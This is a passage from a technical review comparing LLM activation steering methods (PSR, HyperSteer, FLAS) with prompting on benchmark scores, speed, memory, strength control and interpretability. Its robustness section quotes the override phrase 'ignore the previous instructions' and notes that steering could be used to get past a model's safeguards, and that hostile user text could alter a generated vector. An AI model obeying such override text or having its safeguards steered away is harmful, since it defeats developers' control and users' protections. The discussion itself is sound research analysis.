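A fixed vector could reproduce the effect of an instruction only if Δ had the same direction and length at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte found that its length varies a lot. When they instructed Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, to be sycophantic, Δ was large at some tokens and very small at others. It tended to be largest at sentence boundaries and at points where the response could turn towards or away from flattery.

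Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), keeps a single direction z for each concept and layer but lets the strength depend on the activation:

h + α · ReLU(h · w + b) · z

Training sets z, w and b, and the user sets α. The A-PSR version does this at every layer, so one concept on the smaller Gemma needs 26 × (2 × 2,304 + 1) = 119,834 numbers, 52 times as many as a single steering vector.

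Heyman and Vandeputte tried two training objectives. One rewards activations that match those of the prompted model, and the other rewards only a higher probability for the example response. The table gives AxBench scores for concepts in the training set.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| A-PSR, trained to match activations | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| A-PSR, trained on responses | 0.690 | 0.827 |
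| Fixed vector at every layer, trained to match activations | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Fixed vector at every layer, trained on responses | 0.792 | 0.757 |

On the larger Gemma, matching the prompted activations raises both methods' scores by about 0.29, while letting the strength vary adds only about 0.07. Copying prompting's effect on the activations therefore mattered more there than the form of the intervention. On the smaller Gemma, however, matching activations helps A-PSR but makes almost no difference to fixed vectors.

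A-PSR induced evil, sycophancy and hallucination more strongly than prompting did when steering strengths were chosen to make responses as coherent as prompted ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, the difference was about one point on two Llama models and 12 points on Qwen2.5 7B. For these tests, Heyman and Vandeputte removed training responses that were incoherent or lacked the trait.

A-PSR can imitate a prompt very closely. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, Heyman and Vandeputte compared A-PSR's effect on the activations with that of the original instruction. From layer 10 onwards, the two effects differed less than those of two differently worded instructions for the same trait.

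Prompting still did better on some tasks. On formatting instructions from IFEval, the larger Gemma followed 85.7% when prompted and 71.9% with the best version of PSR. One reason is that some instructions contain a detail, such as the number of sections. A vector trained for "multiple sections" can't specify two or three. When Heyman and Vandeputte left out such instructions, A-PSR beat prompting on three of the four models.

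A generator could handle that detail because it starts from a sentence, as prompting does, and the number would be in the description. A generator could also learn to output A-PSR's numbers for each new description, with a prompted Gemma's activations as its training target. It would then be imitating prompting directly, so any practical advantage over prompting would have to come from how it runs.

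### Speed, memory and context

Jin and colleagues measured the speed of both generators on one A100 GPU, with one request at a time. They generated 128 tokens per response and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Base model | Method | Time to process the prompt (ms) | Time per generated token (ms) | Trained parameters in generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | No steering | 35.0 | 34.1 | None |
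| Gemma 2 2B | HyperSteer | 124.1 | 34.8 | 2.62 billion |
| Gemma 2 2B | FLAS | 55.1 | 51.8 | 97.6 million |
| Gemma 2 9B | No steering | 57.0 | 57.2 | None |
| Gemma 2 9B | HyperSteer | 182.3 | 57.9 | 9.17 billion |
| Gemma 2 9B | FLAS | 93.6 | 79.5 | 255 million |

On the smaller Gemma, HyperSteer makes prompt processing about 3.5 times slower but adds almost no time per generated token, because it computes one vector and reuses it throughout the response. FLAS makes prompt processing about 1.6 times slower and each generated token about 1.5 times slower, because it computes a new displacement for every token.

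For most responses, the time per token matters more than the initial delay. An unsteered response of 128 tokens takes about 4.4 seconds. HyperSteer's slower prompt processing adds about 0.1 seconds, while FLAS adds about 2.3 seconds in total. FLAS has the shorter initial delay, but HyperSteer is faster overall for responses longer than about four tokens.

Jin and colleagues expect better code to reduce FLAS's slowdown per token to 25–30% on the smaller model and 18–22% on the larger. This seems plausible because FLAS's three steps, which each pass a token through 98 million parameters, together add only about 11% to the computation of a model with 2.6 billion parameters. Much of the measured delay probably comes from the implementation.

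The measurements don't include prompting, but making the prompt somewhat longer should add little delay, because the unsteered smaller Gemma takes about as long to process a whole prompt as to generate one token. Software can also process a steering instruction once and reuse the result for later requests, because the instruction comes before the user prompt. HyperSteer can't reuse its vector, since the vector depends on the request. The extra prompt tokens would matter more on a server that handles many requests at once.

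HyperSteer also needs far more memory than FLAS. At two bytes per parameter, its generator takes up about 5.2 gigabytes for the smaller Gemma and 18.3 for the larger, roughly doubling the memory needed for weights. FLAS's trained block takes up about 0.2 and 0.5 gigabytes respectively. FLAS's frozen encoder uses the base model's own weights, so the software could share them instead of storing a second copy.

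Adding a finished vector to the residual stream doesn't modify or add any parameters, and Sun and colleagues call activation steering lightweight for this reason. Their description leaves out the generator, which every version except the description-only one has to run for each request.

Steering uses less context than prompting, but the saving is small for a single concept. Three of the steering instructions in Jin and colleagues' case studies are about 60 to 95 words long, each less than 2% of Gemma 2's 8,192-token context window. Saving context matters more for long documents and skills, for which researchers have mostly built adapter generators.

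### Adjusting the strength

Adjustable strength is the advantage that carries over best to generators. A user can multiply HyperSteer's vector by any number, or change FLAS's flow time T without running a new search for each concept.

Wu and colleagues found that every steering method in AxBench gave less relevant answers as steering strength increased. In earlier layers, even the concept score eventually fell. On the larger Gemma, Jin and colleagues compared FLAS with ReFT-r1, difference in means and AcT, which learns to map activations without a concept to activations with it. The three older methods broke down at high strengths, while answers from FLAS stayed relevant and fluent.

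But the methods' strength settings are on different scales, so a flow time of 4 might be a milder intervention than the largest multiplier Jin and colleagues used for another method. Comparing relevance and fluency at settings where the methods have the same concept score would be more informative.

The average concept score can also rise without each response containing more of the concept. It could rise from 0.5 to 1 because twice as many responses use legal terminology, each to the same degree as before. Someone who wants slightly formal writing needs to control how formal each response is, and the AxBench averages don't show whether FLAS makes that possible.

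Prompting is adjustable too, though less precisely. A user can ask for one legal term or for legal terms in every sentence. AxBench and SteerScope use one prompt wording for each concept, so they don't test how well prompts can vary a concept's strength. FLAS's setting is still easier for software to control, since it is a number that can be changed without rewriting the instruction.

### How interpretable the intervention is

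AxBench, by Wu and colleagues, provides some evidence for the interpretability argument. A ReFT-r1 vector can both detect a concept in text and steer a model to produce it. AxBench measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept gets a higher detection score than one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ReFT-r1 averaged 0.938 and difference in means averaged 0.942, slightly above the 0.929 from asking GPT-4o-mini whether the concept was present.

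The versions of HyperSteer that take the user prompt as input drop the detection objective. Sun and colleagues say they were interested only in steering, and they report no detection results. The best version also produces a different vector for each user prompt, so no single direction represents legal terminology. Heyman and Vandeputte similarly describe older methods that compute a separate vector for each request as more expressive but harder to interpret.

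HyperSteer's vectors for the same concept point in similar directions, so researchers could average them and test whether the average detects the concept. A high AUROC would give HyperSteer some of the interpretability that ReFT-r1 has. FLAS would be harder to summarize this way because its displacements vary from token to token. Jin and colleagues treat its paths as a source of information about activation space, but a path doesn't explain why the steered model chose particular words.

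PSR is easier to inspect, even though its strength also varies by token. Each layer has one direction and one strength per token, so researchers can mark the words where it intervenes most.

Anyone can read a prompt and check whether it describes the intended behavior, although they can't tell from the text how the model will process it. A concept description given to a generator is just as readable, but the user also has to trust that the generator converted it into the right steering intervention. A generator therefore has no advantage over a prompt for someone who wants to know what they asked the model to do.

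### When instructions are forgotten or overridden

A steering vector could have a more lasting effect than a prompt because the software adds it at every token, however long the conversation gets. A user can't remove it by writing "ignore the previous instructions". Steering might also help with a misaligned model, since a model that pursues aims its developers didn't intend might disregard an instruction. For the same reason, steering could help people override a model's safeguards, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge.

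The argument is weaker for generators that take the user prompt as input. HyperSteer's best version computes its vector from the base model's activations on that prompt, so a hostile message could change the vector. The velocity in FLAS also depends on activations that the user's text helps produce. HyperSteer's description-only version avoids this problem because its vector is the same for every request.

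Continuing to add a fixed vector doesn't guarantee a constant effect on the output. Heyman and Vandeputte found that adding vectors at one layer initially made activations less similar to a prompted model's than they were without steering, but the similarity increased in later layers. They suggest that the model can partly return to its usual behavior after a vector is added.

Sun and colleagues use jailbreaks and forgotten instructions to motivate HyperSteer, but they report no test of either. Jin and colleagues evaluated FLAS only on AxBench, where each test is a single request and a fairly short response. Yang and colleagues included harmful requests, but they measured whether steering towards an unrelated concept made the model more likely to answer them, not whether an attack could remove the concept.

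Their closest test of robustness used other languages, where prompting kept more of its effect than either generator did. That result may not hold under attack, because an attempt to cancel an instruction may cause different problems than a change of language.

LatentSkill provides some evidence in favor of generated adapters. Its agent withstood a prompt attack better when its skill was in an adapter than when it was in the prompt. The agent was playing a text game, so the result may not apply to steering vectors or to the concepts in AxBench.

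A direct comparison would be simple to run. Researchers could set the same concept, such as rental equipment, with FLAS, HyperSteer and a prompt, continue the conversation for twenty turns, and then have the user ask the model to stop mentioning it. They could measure persistence as the share of the original concept score that each method kept. They would also need to score relevance, because a model that keeps talking about rental equipment after the user has asked it to stop may be a worse assistant.

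### Convenience

These methods can all start from the same description of a new concept, but they differ in what else they need.

| | Prompt written by another model | Fixed template | HyperSteer | FLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup for a new concept | One call to the writer | None | None | One pass through two encoder layers |
| Extra network for each request | None | None | Generator runs once | Trained block runs at every token |
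| Access to activations | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Change of base model | Same instruction can be tried | Same template can be tried | New generator needed | New trained block needed |

The biggest practical obstacle to steering is probably access to the model's internals, which Sun and colleagues acknowledge HyperSteer needs and prompting doesn't. A customer who can only send text to a commercial model can't add a vector to its residual stream. The company that runs the model could offer steering, but it would have to train and maintain the hypernetwork.

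Changing the base model also takes more work with steering than with prompting. When Jin and colleagues adapted FLAS to Qwen3-4B, they had to change several parts of the trained block to match Qwen's design, then train the new 134-million-parameter block for up to 60,000 steps. An existing prompt may work less well on a new model, but a user can try it immediately.

AxBench's prompting baseline requires a paid call to GPT-4o-mini for each concept, so Jin and colleagues list prompting as unable to handle new concepts without setup.

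The cost is small, however. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each example response from GPT-4o-mini, and a short instruction probably costs about the same. Users need only one instruction per concept, which they can reuse for every request, and they can also write it themselves.

Users with access to the activations can combine steering with prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte left IFEval's formatting instructions in the prompt and added single-layer PSR. The smaller Gemma then followed 83.2% of the instructions, compared with 66.8% under prompting alone, and the larger model improved from 85.7% to 93.1%. Coherence fell from 88.6 to 84.5 out of 100 on the smaller model and hardly changed on the larger. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues report testing this combination with their generators, although a fixed template and FLAS could use the same description.
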